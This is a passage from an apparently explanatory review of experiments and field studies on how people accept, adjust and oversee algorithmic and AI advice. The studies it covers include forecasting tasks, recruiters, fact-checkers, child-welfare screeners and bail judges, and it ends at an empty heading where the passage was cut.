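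Participants forecast real high-school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. The researchers told them that experts had built a model from thousands of students' records using the same nine facts, and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between the model's forecasts and their own for 20 students, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers randomly varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose the model.

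| Study | Changes open to people who chose the model | Share who chose the model | Average change they made (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (288 people) | None | 32% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 4.7 |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 |
| Study 2 (816 people) | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 71% | 5.0 |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
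| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

In Study 2, cutting the limit on adjustments from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect on people's willingness to use the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but did not much mind how little. They did not test a limit below 2 percentiles, so even less control might not attract anyone.

People also used less control than they had. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by about 5 on average. According to the manuscript, people in Study 1 who could overrule ten forecasts changed 8.5 of them, and only 39% used all ten changes. Others in Study 1 saw all of the model's forecasts and could change them as much as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average. The difference was 18.7 percentiles for people who had to choose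 between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, and who made their forecasts without seeing the model's.

These figures measure something closer to acceptance than to reliance on particular advice. Participants committed to the model or turned it down before seeing any of its forecasts for the students in question. Those who turned it down never saw its forecasts at all, so they could not have been responding to an error in a particular case.

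People apparently prefer not to commit in advance to forecasts they cannot change, whether the forecasts come from a model or a person. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, letting participants adjust the model's forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model over their own judgment from 46% to 69%. When the alternative was another participant's forecasts, the same freedom to adjust raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%, a similar increase. Control therefore does not seem to work by reducing a special distrust of machines.

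Other researchers have tried to raise acceptance by changing how they describe the algorithm. In the 2015 studies, participants thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies with 1,167 people on financial and health tasks, in which people used an algorithm more when it was labelled as "learning". Use of the labelled algorithms also rose faster than use of the others once accuracy improved beyond a threshold. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments to see whether ways of reducing aversion work in more than one field.

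### Effects on accuracy, satisfaction and tolerance

In Studies 1 and 2, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts and earned more than people who could not, because more of them used the model instead of relying on their own forecasts. The people who could not adjust it were no worse at forecasting on their own.

Study 3 separated the effect of adjusting the model's forecasts from the effect of choosing to use the model. In a first round of ten forecasts, 818 people used a method the researchers assigned them, so no one could refuse the model. Half had to accept its forecasts unchanged, a quarter could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. People who could change the forecasts freely were significantly less accurate than those who had to accept them. The group with the 10-percentile limit fell in between and did not differ significantly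 from either.

Participants then learned how they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who chose to adjust within the limit had an average error of 17.9 percentiles in this second round, those who used the model unchanged 18.2, those who adjusted freely 20.3, and those who relied on themselves 24.5. These people chose their own methods, so the groups may differ in other ways, but the figures give a rough idea of where the benefit in Study 1 came from. Suppose 32% of people use the model unchanged and the rest rely on themselves. Their average error is

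0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 ≈ 22.5

If 76% use the model with limited adjustments, it is

0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 ≈ 19.5

About 2.8 of the 3 percentiles of improvement come from more people using the model. The remaining 0.2 comes from the gap between 18.2 and 17.9, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

In the first round, being able to adjust forecasts made people more satisfied with the process, and people with the limit were as satisfied as people without one. Both groups were only slightly more confident that the process had worked well than people who could not adjust forecasts, and the difference was not statistically significant.

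For the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had used it unchanged. A period of control therefore seems to make some people more willing to give up control. Another possible explanation, which Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge, is that people in the no-change group favoured their own judgment because they had made no forecasts of their own and so had not found out how hard the task was.

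The manuscript also claims that control made people "more tolerant of errors". Dietvorst and colleagues had asked participants to rate their satisfaction and confidence before and after they learned how large their errors were. Ratings fell significantly only among people who could not adjust the model. The published paper omits this comparison, explaining in a footnote that participants had also read about two other forecasting methods before they gave the second rating, so the fall might not have been a reaction to the errors. People who had just used the model unchanged might well have become less satisfied when they learned that others could adjust it. The published results show that people liked having control, but not that it made them more tolerant of errors.

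### Whether this control is oversight

A limit on adjustments is also a limit on repairs. If the model's forecast is m, the truth is y and the user may move the forecast by at most L, the final forecast f satisfies

|f − y| ≥ |m − y| − L

If a forecast is 40 percentiles off and the user can adjust it by at most 2, an error of at least 38 remains, even if the user knows the right answer. Under the EU's AI Act, a person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output in any particular situation. A user limited to 2-percentile adjustments could not do that, and neither could a user who had already made all ten changes allowed by a quota. People in Study 2 were almost as willing to use a model that they could barely correct as one that they could correct five times as much, so their willingness is weak evidence of whether they could oversee it.

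Letting people overrule ten forecasts is the arrangement closest to an override, because they can completely correct a large error. It raised use of the model as much as limited adjustment did, but its effect on accuracy was less reliable. In the manuscript's Study 2, which the published paper leaves out of its main text, 1,040 people did the airline task. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 77% of those who could overrule ten of the 20. Yet the people who could overrule ten were no more accurate than those who could change none. Some who chose the model altered its forecasts considerably, and those who rejected it forecast especially badly. When people could adjust every forecast by up to 5 ranks, 75% chose the model and the forecasts were better.

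Dietvorst and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much people can adjust an algorithm's forecasts. They cite five earlier studies in which such adjustments often made forecasts worse, and argue that the gain from wider use of the algorithm can outweigh this harm, especially if people can change only a little. Massey made the same case in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton: "The more of their opinion is in there, the worse it performs." Simmons added that people would not use algorithms 100%, but that getting them to 99% "massively improves their judgments".

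This is a good argument for the task they studied. The model was more accurate than its users and had all the information they had, so a human reviewer could add little. The argument is weaker when people know something the model does not. A proof in later research on recruiters shows that aversion to algorithms can even help a team in some conditions. The manuscript cites a study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, in which experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced errors but their small ones did not help. A tight limit on adjustments in those companies would have blocked the changes that helped and allowed only the small ones. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that their recommendation may not suit such cases.

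Their experiments also could not show how well people detect serious failures. The researchers planted no gross errors, and the published results report average accuracy, not whether people made larger changes when the model was further from the truth. By contrast, in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave people judging defendants incorrect advice from a supposed AI system, and found that the advice affected their judgments.

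Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran the test most relevant to oversight. In *Putting a human in the loop*, they gave the student-score task to 292 people in Switzerland, most of them university students. Participants chose between forecasts from the model and forecasts from another person. The researchers had chosen two sets of forecasts that hardly differed, and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the forecasts unchanged, while the other could adjust them without limit.

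People chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust it, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. This increase is much smaller than in the original studies, but the choice was also different because nobody could rely on their own unaided judgment. Being able to adjust the model also made people more confident in the forecasts they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), although those forecasts were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

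This loss is consistent with the gains that Dietvorst and colleagues found. In their first two studies, letting people adjust the model led more of them to use it instead of their own much worse forecasts. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the model, so wider use of the model did not improve accuracy, and the adjustments reduced it. Whether adjustable AI improves decisions therefore depends heavily on what people would do without it.

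Sele and Chugunova also compared the changes people made to good and bad forecasts. They counted a forecast as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as about a quarter were. People adjusted 60% of the forecasts with large errors and 64% of the others. Their adjustments averaged 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for the rest. The pattern was the same whether the forecast came from the model or from a person. People intervened often, but they showed no ability to pick out the forecasts that most needed correction.

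A likely reason is that participants saw only the facts the model had already used. The model's largest errors are for students whose results do not fit their profiles, and nobody can recognise such a student from the profile alone. An employee who can telephone an applicant or examine a patient has a better chance of noticing an error. The result shows that the freedom to change an answer is of little use to a reviewer who has no independent way to check it, but it is not evidence that people can never catch large errors.

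In the Wharton interview, Massey described graduate schools that received a model's ranking of applicants and could change it as much as they wanted. Staff were sceptical at first but gradually came to use the ranking almost unchanged, which Massey offered as a reason to give people discretion. Their reliance on it may have been sensible if the model ranked applicants better than they did, but it could also mean that they had stopped reading the files.

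## Recruiters given more and less accurate AI

An employer can also try to raise acceptance by showing staff that a system is accurate, which in the technology acceptance model increases its perceived usefulness. This evidence may also make people check the system less, since checking an accurate system rarely turns up a mistake. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested this on professional recruiters and concluded that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions because it keeps people attentive.

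### The experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from an online freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite to interview based only on mathematical ability. They could invite as many people as they liked and earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that measures mathematical ability, so each one had a correct answer. Recruiters saw the applicant's name and a row of buttons that opened parts of the CV. The website recorded their clicks and the time they spent.

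Dell'Acqua randomly divided the recruiters into four groups. One group had no AI. The other three each had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and the recruiters knew roughly how accurate theirs was. The 85% version was the best algorithm from an earlier project in which about 400 software engineers tried to predict the same scores. The "perfect" version simply gave the correct answers.

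Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which they received no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions. Each group's figure below is the average for recruiters without AI plus the group's estimated difference from that average.

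| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

### Accuracy and effort

Recruiters with the 85% AI made correct interview decisions one percentage point less often than those with the 75% AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua relies more on the measure weighted by confidence, which runs from 1 for a wrong decision to 10 for a right one when the recruiter is extremely confident. The group with the 75% AI scored 0.21 points higher on this measure, which is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). The evidence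 that the less accurate AI led to better decisions is weak, and it depends on how sure recruiters felt, which does not affect who gets an interview.

Popular accounts have made the result sound stronger. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls it "clear and striking". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, but the difference was not significant.

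The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. Those with the 85% AI spent nearly as long as those with no AI, so it is misleading to say that they fell asleep. The recruiters with the 75% AI were the unusual group, taking 50% longer than those working alone. They did not open significantly more parts of the CV, so they may have spent the extra time weighing the AI's advice against their own opinion.

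As Collins points out, recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its advice, but they were right only 74% of the time. Those with the perfect AI overruled it 15% of the time, although they had been told it was correct more than 99% of the time, and every override was a mistake. In this experiment, underreliance reduced accuracy far more than any loss of attention did. Collins concludes that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense for guessing a test score from a short CV, but real hiring involves other qualities, and information that the algorithm may lack.

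Dell'Acqua does not report separately how often recruiters followed right and wrong advice, and the reported averages are hard to reconcile. A recruiter who ignored the 75%-accurate AI and was right 72% of the time would still agree with it on about 61% of applications, if their mistakes were unrelated. Recruiters who had this AI followed it on only 53%. If the reported averages are right, these recruiters rejected about 95% of its wrong advice, which is implausible for people who would otherwise have been right 72% of the time. The experiment therefore does not reliably measure how well recruiters told right advice from wrong.

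Dell'Acqua also estimated that following the AI more often lowered accuracy, but only the result for the confidence-weighted measure came close to statistical significance. To calculate this, Dell'Acqua attributed the whole difference between the 75% and 85% groups to how often they followed advice, even though the groups received different advice.

### Experienced recruiters

According to Dell'Acqua, most of the benefit of the 75% AI came from experienced recruiters. Among the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience, this AI raised confidence-weighted accuracy by 0.29 points, compared with 0.12 among the rest. The perfect AI helped experienced recruiters less than the others, raising their share of correct decisions by 11 percentage points compared with 17. This suggests that experienced recruiters were more inclined to trust their own judgment even when they should not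 have.

A similar pattern appeared among the 30% who had used AI advice in recruitment before. With the 75% AI, they spent 16 seconds longer per application than similar recruiters with no AI, while recruiters new to AI advice spent 7 seconds longer. But some of these groups contained fewer than 50 people, and the standard errors are too large to show that experience changed any AI's effect on accuracy.

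The results do not support another claim in the paper's abstract, that recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work with it better and improved. Their advantage over recruiters with no AI was almost the same in the first 16 of the main applications as in the last 16. The extra time they spent fell from 12 seconds to 8.

### The description of the AI

The experiment changed both the AI's accuracy and what recruiters believed about it, whereas most measures to raise acceptance change only the belief. The instructions also used warmer language for the more accurate AI. They described the 85% accurate version as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the 75% accurate version as performing "well" and making "some mistakes".

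Collins suspects that some of these words had an effect and that the percentages did not. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. An experiment that mixed the descriptions and the algorithms could show whether the wording was responsible. If it was, an employer could keep staff attentive by describing a good system more soberly instead of giving them a worse one.

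### A model of when to check

Dell'Acqua explains the predicted loss of attention with a mathematical model. A candidate is either strong or weak, and a machine gives the recruiter a signal s between 0 and 1. The signal has density as^(a−1) for strong candidates and a(1−s)^(a−1) for weak ones, where a is the machine's precision. When a is 1, the signal carries no information. As a grows, strong candidates receive signals closer to 1 and weak ones closer to 0.

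If half of all candidates are strong, the probability that a candidate with signal s is strong is

P = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. The recruiter can decide from the signal alone or learn the truth by checking, which subtracts C from that value for things such as time and effort. Checking is worthwhile when P, the probability that the candidate is strong, lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, the recruiter checks every candidate unless the signal makes one answer at least 80% likely. With a signal of 0.85 and a precision of 2, the candidate is 85% likely to be strong, and the recruiter invites them without checking. With the same signal and a precision of 1.5, the probability is only 70%, so the recruiter checks.

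Mistakes get through only when the recruiter does not check. That happens when the signal is below a cut-off s* or above 1 − s*, where

s* = r/(1 + r) and r = (C/(1 − C))^(1/(a−1))

The recruiter and the machine together then misjudge a share (s*)^a of all candidates, compared with (½)^a for the machine alone. The table gives results for C = 0.2, including cases in which the recruiter is mistaken about the machine.

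| True precision | Precision the recruiter believes | Machine's own errors | Candidates checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 35% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% | 88% | 0.35% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 35% | 63% | 8.9% |

The machine with a precision of 2 makes fewer errors than the one with a precision of 1.5, but the recruiter working with it makes nearly three times as many errors as the recruiter working with the less precise machine. This is because the recruiter leaves 40% of candidates unchecked instead of 10%, while the share of unchecked decisions that are wrong falls only from 14% to 10%.

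This is an instance of Dell'Acqua's Theorem 1, that a more precise AI can result in less precise joint decisions. The joint error rate is zero when the machine is useless, because the recruiter checks everyone, and it approaches zero again as the machine becomes perfect. In this example, it peaks at about 4.4%, when the machine is wrong about 20% of the time. The joint rate returns to 1.4% only after the machine's own error rate falls below 4%.

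In the model, a more accurate machine can raise or lower the joint error rate, depending on C, the burden of checking. When C is 0.1, replacing a machine that is right 75% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time raises joint errors from 1.0% to 1.6%. When C is 0.2, the two machines lead to almost identical rates, 4.0% and 4.1%. When C is 0.3, the better machine lowers joint errors from 9.0% to 7.1%. Predicting which group of recruiters would do better therefore requires an estimate of how burdensome they found checking. The model also implies that people with no AI should work hardest, but in the experiment the recruiters with the 75% AI spent the most time.

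### The price of greater accuracy

The recruiter makes fewer errors with the worse machine because they check more. If each check counts as a loss of 0.2 and each wrong decision as a loss of 1, the recruiter's total loss over a hundred candidates is 19.4 with the worse machine (precision 1.5) and 16.0 with the better one (precision 2). The recruiter is therefore better off with the better machine, and checking less is sensible. An employer who bears more of the harm from a bad decision might still prefer the recruiter to check more.

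One solution is to pay more for correct decisions. In the example, the employer would have to raise the reward by about two-thirds to get joint errors with the better machine back down to 1.4%. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that paying for accuracy alone stops working as AI improves, and proposes an audit-based scheme that sustains some effort at a finite cost however accurate the AI is.

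### Algorithm aversion in the model

Under Theorem 2, algorithm aversion makes joint decisions more precise. Dell'Acqua models aversion as a belief that the machine is less precise than it is. In the table, a recruiter who believes the machine's precision is 1.5 when it is 2 checks 88% of candidates instead of 60%, and lets through 0.35% of errors instead of 4.0%. A measure to raise acceptance that corrected this belief would increase the errors that get through more than tenfold. A measure that oversold the weaker machine would do more damage, raising joint errors from 1.4% to 8.9%.

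Both results concern accuracy alone. When checking is also counted, a recruiter who underrates the AI does worse than one who judges it correctly, at 18.0 per hundred candidates instead of 16.0 (lower is better).

The theorem depends on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort always finds the truth. Doubting the AI then leads to more checking, and checking can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this rules out cases in which a person is too confident to listen to an AI that is more accurate than they are. Research on algorithm aversion, including the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, is mostly about those cases.

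A small change to the model shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a check gives the wrong answer with probability e, and recruiters still choose when to check as if checks were perfect. With the machine of precision 2, the joint error rates are

- 4.0% + 60% × e for a recruiter who judges the machine correctly
- 0.35% + 88% × e for a recruiter who underrates it

Algorithm aversion reduces errors only if e is below about 13%, and the machine of precision 1.5 gives a lower joint error rate only if e is below about 9%. Recruiters in the experiment who worked without AI were wrong 28% of the time. If e is 28%, joint errors are about 21% for a recruiter who judges the better machine correctly, 25% for one who underrates it and 26% for one with the worse machine. Dell'Acqua expects the tension between AI quality and effort to persist when checks are imperfect. People would still check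 less as the machine improved, but with checks this unreliable, checking less would reduce errors.

People can also reject advice without making any extra effort. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), a treatment meant to make participants care about their image reduced how often they followed AI recommendations by 4.5 percentage points. Participants knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, but the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. They spent no more time on their decisions and their performance fell, so their reluctance to follow the AI did not bring the benefit predicted by Theorem 2.

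### Better AI and total output

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, built a model that seems to contradict Theorem 1. In the model, a worker with limited time decides how long to review each piece of AI output. When the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always increases the number of successful projects, because the worker spends less time on each project and completes more.

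However, the number of successes can rise while the quality of each piece of work falls. Qi and Wang's condition for the best review time t is

t + t₀ + 1 = e^(αs + t)

where t₀ is the time needed to set up a project and αs measures the AI's ability. Rearranging it shows that a project fails with probability 1/(t + t₀ + 1), which rises as the worker cuts review time. Suppose set-up takes one hour, and a review lasting t hours corrects a wrong answer with probability 1 − e^(−t). With no AI, the worker completes 0.32 successful projects an hour and 32% of projects fail. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the worker does no reviewing at all and completes 0.50 successful projects an hour, but half of all projects fail. That could be a good bargain for advertising copy and a terrible one for medical reports. Within the range where people still review the work, the model agrees with Theorem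 1 about the accuracy of each decision.

The models differ more on what happens when workers have mistaken beliefs about the AI. In Qi and Wang's model, workers who underrate the AI spend too long on each project, so they complete fewer successful projects than they could. Workers who overrate it check too little, so an improvement in the AI can reduce the total number of successes. This supports correcting people's beliefs about an AI in either direction, but not raising acceptance by making them think it is better than it is.

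Experiments with improved AI do not closely match either model. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use either no AI or one of 13 language models. On analysis and writing tasks, experts graded unaided work 3.5 out of 7 on average. The models' own answers improved with the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. Yet people who used a model averaged about 4.3 whether it was weak or strong.

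Better AI therefore did not reduce the quality of joint work, but people failed to pass on the improvement in the AI's answers. People using the strongest models made good drafts worse. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. Merali suggests that they worked to a fixed standard. A worker who does this would use a better AI to finish sooner, much as Dell'Acqua's model predicts. But checking less cannot by itself explain why the final work was worse than the AI's own answer.

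### How fact-checkers responded to AI predictions

A large fact-checking experiment gives a closer test of how people respond to more certain AI. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time of the experiment in 2024. The researchers had calibrated them, so about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

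They used the answers to estimate V(x), the probability that a person is right after seeing an AI estimate of x. They call V a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows it can predict how accurate any policy for sharing AI estimates will be, provided people respond only to x. They then tested five such policies on 2,000 new participants. The results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions from the first stage.

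Dell'Acqua's model also implies a particular V. When C is 0.2, it predicts that people will check, and so perform perfectly, whenever x is between 0.2 and 0.8, and will otherwise do only as well as the AI. The fact-checkers did not behave this way.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy in Dell'Acqua's model | Estimated accuracy of fact-checkers | Accuracy of simply following the AI |
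|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 100% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 100% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 100% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | 81% |

People were least accurate on statements where the AI's confidence was low, but in the model, their checking of such statements is perfect. They still did better than the AI on these statements, so their effort had some value, but it fell far short of guaranteeing a correct answer.

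The estimated curve, V, is roughly convex, bending upwards towards both ends. This implies that more exact information raises accuracy on average. Suppose an AI gives 70% for a group of statements when it could have given 50% for half of them and 90% for the rest. If V is convex, showing people the separate figures leads to at least as many correct answers as showing only the average. If people abruptly stopped checking once the AI was confident enough, as in Dell'Acqua's model, V would not be convex and hiding some information could help. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this, and note the contrast with Dell'Acqua's findings.

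The researchers found that seeing the AI's predictions reduced people's effort. Participants used outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw the AI's estimate and 69% when they did not, and the average time they spent fell from about 48 seconds to 45. They also spent about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certain to be true than when it put the chance at 50%. The researchers estimate that this loss of effort reduced the accuracy of people's own judgments by only 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated as probably false. With the AI's help, people were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% without it.

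Agarwal and colleagues describe their effect on effort as smaller than the reduction of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment. The 40% figure compares recruiters who had the 85%-accurate AI with those who had the 75%-accurate AI. The closer comparison is between recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI and those with no AI. Recruiters with the AI spent about 7% less time, a difference that was not statistically significant. On this comparison, having an AI adviser reduced effort only modestly in both experiments.

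Differences between the two tasks may have helped the fact-checkers. They saw the AI's confidence for each statement, so they could focus on those where it was low, and they learned the right answer after every statement. The recruiters knew their AI's overall accuracy and that it made its mistakes on close calls, but they received no feedback in the main part of the task.

### Overconfidence and the limits of persuasion

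When the AI was confident, the fact-checkers would have been more accurate if they had followed it. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that persuading them to give the AI's estimates their proper weight would have raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, while correcting their overconfidence in their own information would have raised it by 1.7 points. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true.

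If this holds elsewhere, showing people that a system is accurate will do little to help those whose real mistake is overrating their own judgment. It may not hold for professionals, since an earlier study by Agarwal and others found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight but were not overconfident in their own judgment.

In the best policy that Agarwal and colleagues tested, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its estimate. This policy required no persuasion and was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7%, when people decided the remaining statements without seeing the AI's estimate. However, nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes under this policy, so average accuracy rises but human oversight of those cases is lost.

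The researchers also estimated how a better AI would change these results. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it had access to the web. If people reviewed every statement and could see Sol's estimate, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than for the AI alone but much higher than people achieved with GPT-4o. The best policy would leave people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. Even these figures may overstate how much human reviewers add, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes by Sol that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

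## Child-welfare screeners and judges who override a score

Dell'Acqua's argument that doubting an AI improves decisions assumes that people who make an effort find the truth. If they often don't, a measure that raises acceptance and makes them check less may do little harm. Two field studies examined professionals who could overrule a risk score in real cases. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania made up for many of the score's errors, but most judges in one American city made worse decisions than they would have by following the score.

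### The hotline in Allegheny County

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each case, which means sending an investigator. The county holds hundreds of pieces of data on the people involved, more than a call worker can easily weigh. In August 2016 it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a risk score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates how likely the authorities are to place each child outside the home, and another estimates how likely someone is to report the child again. Staff see the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for placement, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

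The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from wrong inputs, because its database queries sometimes returned a zero when the records contained something else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how staff respond to errors. They recalculated each score from the corrected data and compared it with the one that staff had seen. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced, whether or not it predicted the child's outcome well. They left out calls that the law required staff to investigate and families already under investigation. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

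Staff screened in 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. The 66% includes the mislabelled cases, so the rate for correctly labelled ones must have been higher. Staff therefore distinguished somewhat between right and wrong advice, but they still investigated most of the families that the tool had wrongly flagged. Some of those investigations were probably justified, because a case can deserve one without scoring 18.

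Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose risk had been understated, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Outside the highest range, however, staff showed little sign of recognising scores that were too high.

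The staff had accepted the tool to some extent. They screened in about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but the rate for cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. They still departed from the tool more often when it was wrong.

### What the screeners could see

The screeners also had the caller's account and direct access to the county's records. The fault affected the inputs to the score but not the records, so a worker who looked up a family could find a history that the tool had counted as zero. Staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this experience may have helped, and ask whether later hires who have always worked with a score would do as well.

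The tool showed neither the reasons for its scores nor the data behind them. Showing the data might have exposed the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff might instead have trusted the displayed summary and stopped opening the original records.

These results do not show that anyone noticed a wrong score. A worker who judged each case from the call and the records, and barely glanced at the score, would also have screened in more of the families whose risk it understated. Either way, the protection came from staff forming their own view of the case. An effort to raise acceptance would have removed that protection if it led staff to use the score instead of the records, but not necessarily if it led them to use both. The evidence is limited because nobody assigned the wrong scores at random and many of the errors were small.

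### Judges and a pretrial risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant can go free until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The system recommended detaining defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of all defendants, and releasing everyone else, often with conditions such as regular check-ins.

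Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, rejecting 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence, which the researchers call pretrial misconduct. The researchers could therefore judge their decisions by that single standard.

Applying this standard is difficult, because a defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss court or commit an offence outside. If a judge detains someone against the system's advice, nobody learns what that person would have done. Judges also differ in strictness, and one who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct without being especially good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

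ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M(judge) is the share of a judge's released defendants who later missed court or were rearrested. M(algorithm) is what that share would have been if the court had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. A positive ΔM means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate M(algorithm), which they did in four steps.

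1. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges dealt with similar defendants on average.
2. For all defendants at or below a certain risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released.
3. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Its value there estimates how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released everyone at or below that score. Many judges already released nearly all low-risk defendants, so the line did not have to extend far.
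4. They repeated this for other risk scores until they had an estimate for every judge's release rate. They then corrected the results for chance, because a judge with few cases could look good or bad by luck.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

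Other figures in the paper show that detention tracked risk poorly. Of the 83% of defendants who went free before trial, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. If all defendants had gone free, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. These figures imply that only about 9% of the defendants who stayed in jail would have missed court or been rearrested if released. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but there is little sign that the judges were detaining the riskier defendants.

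The weaker judges do not seem to have done worse because they were pursuing other goals, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the analysis for violent offences alone, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The weighted analysis put 91% of judges below the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, so the weaker judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for fairness.

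### What set the better judges apart

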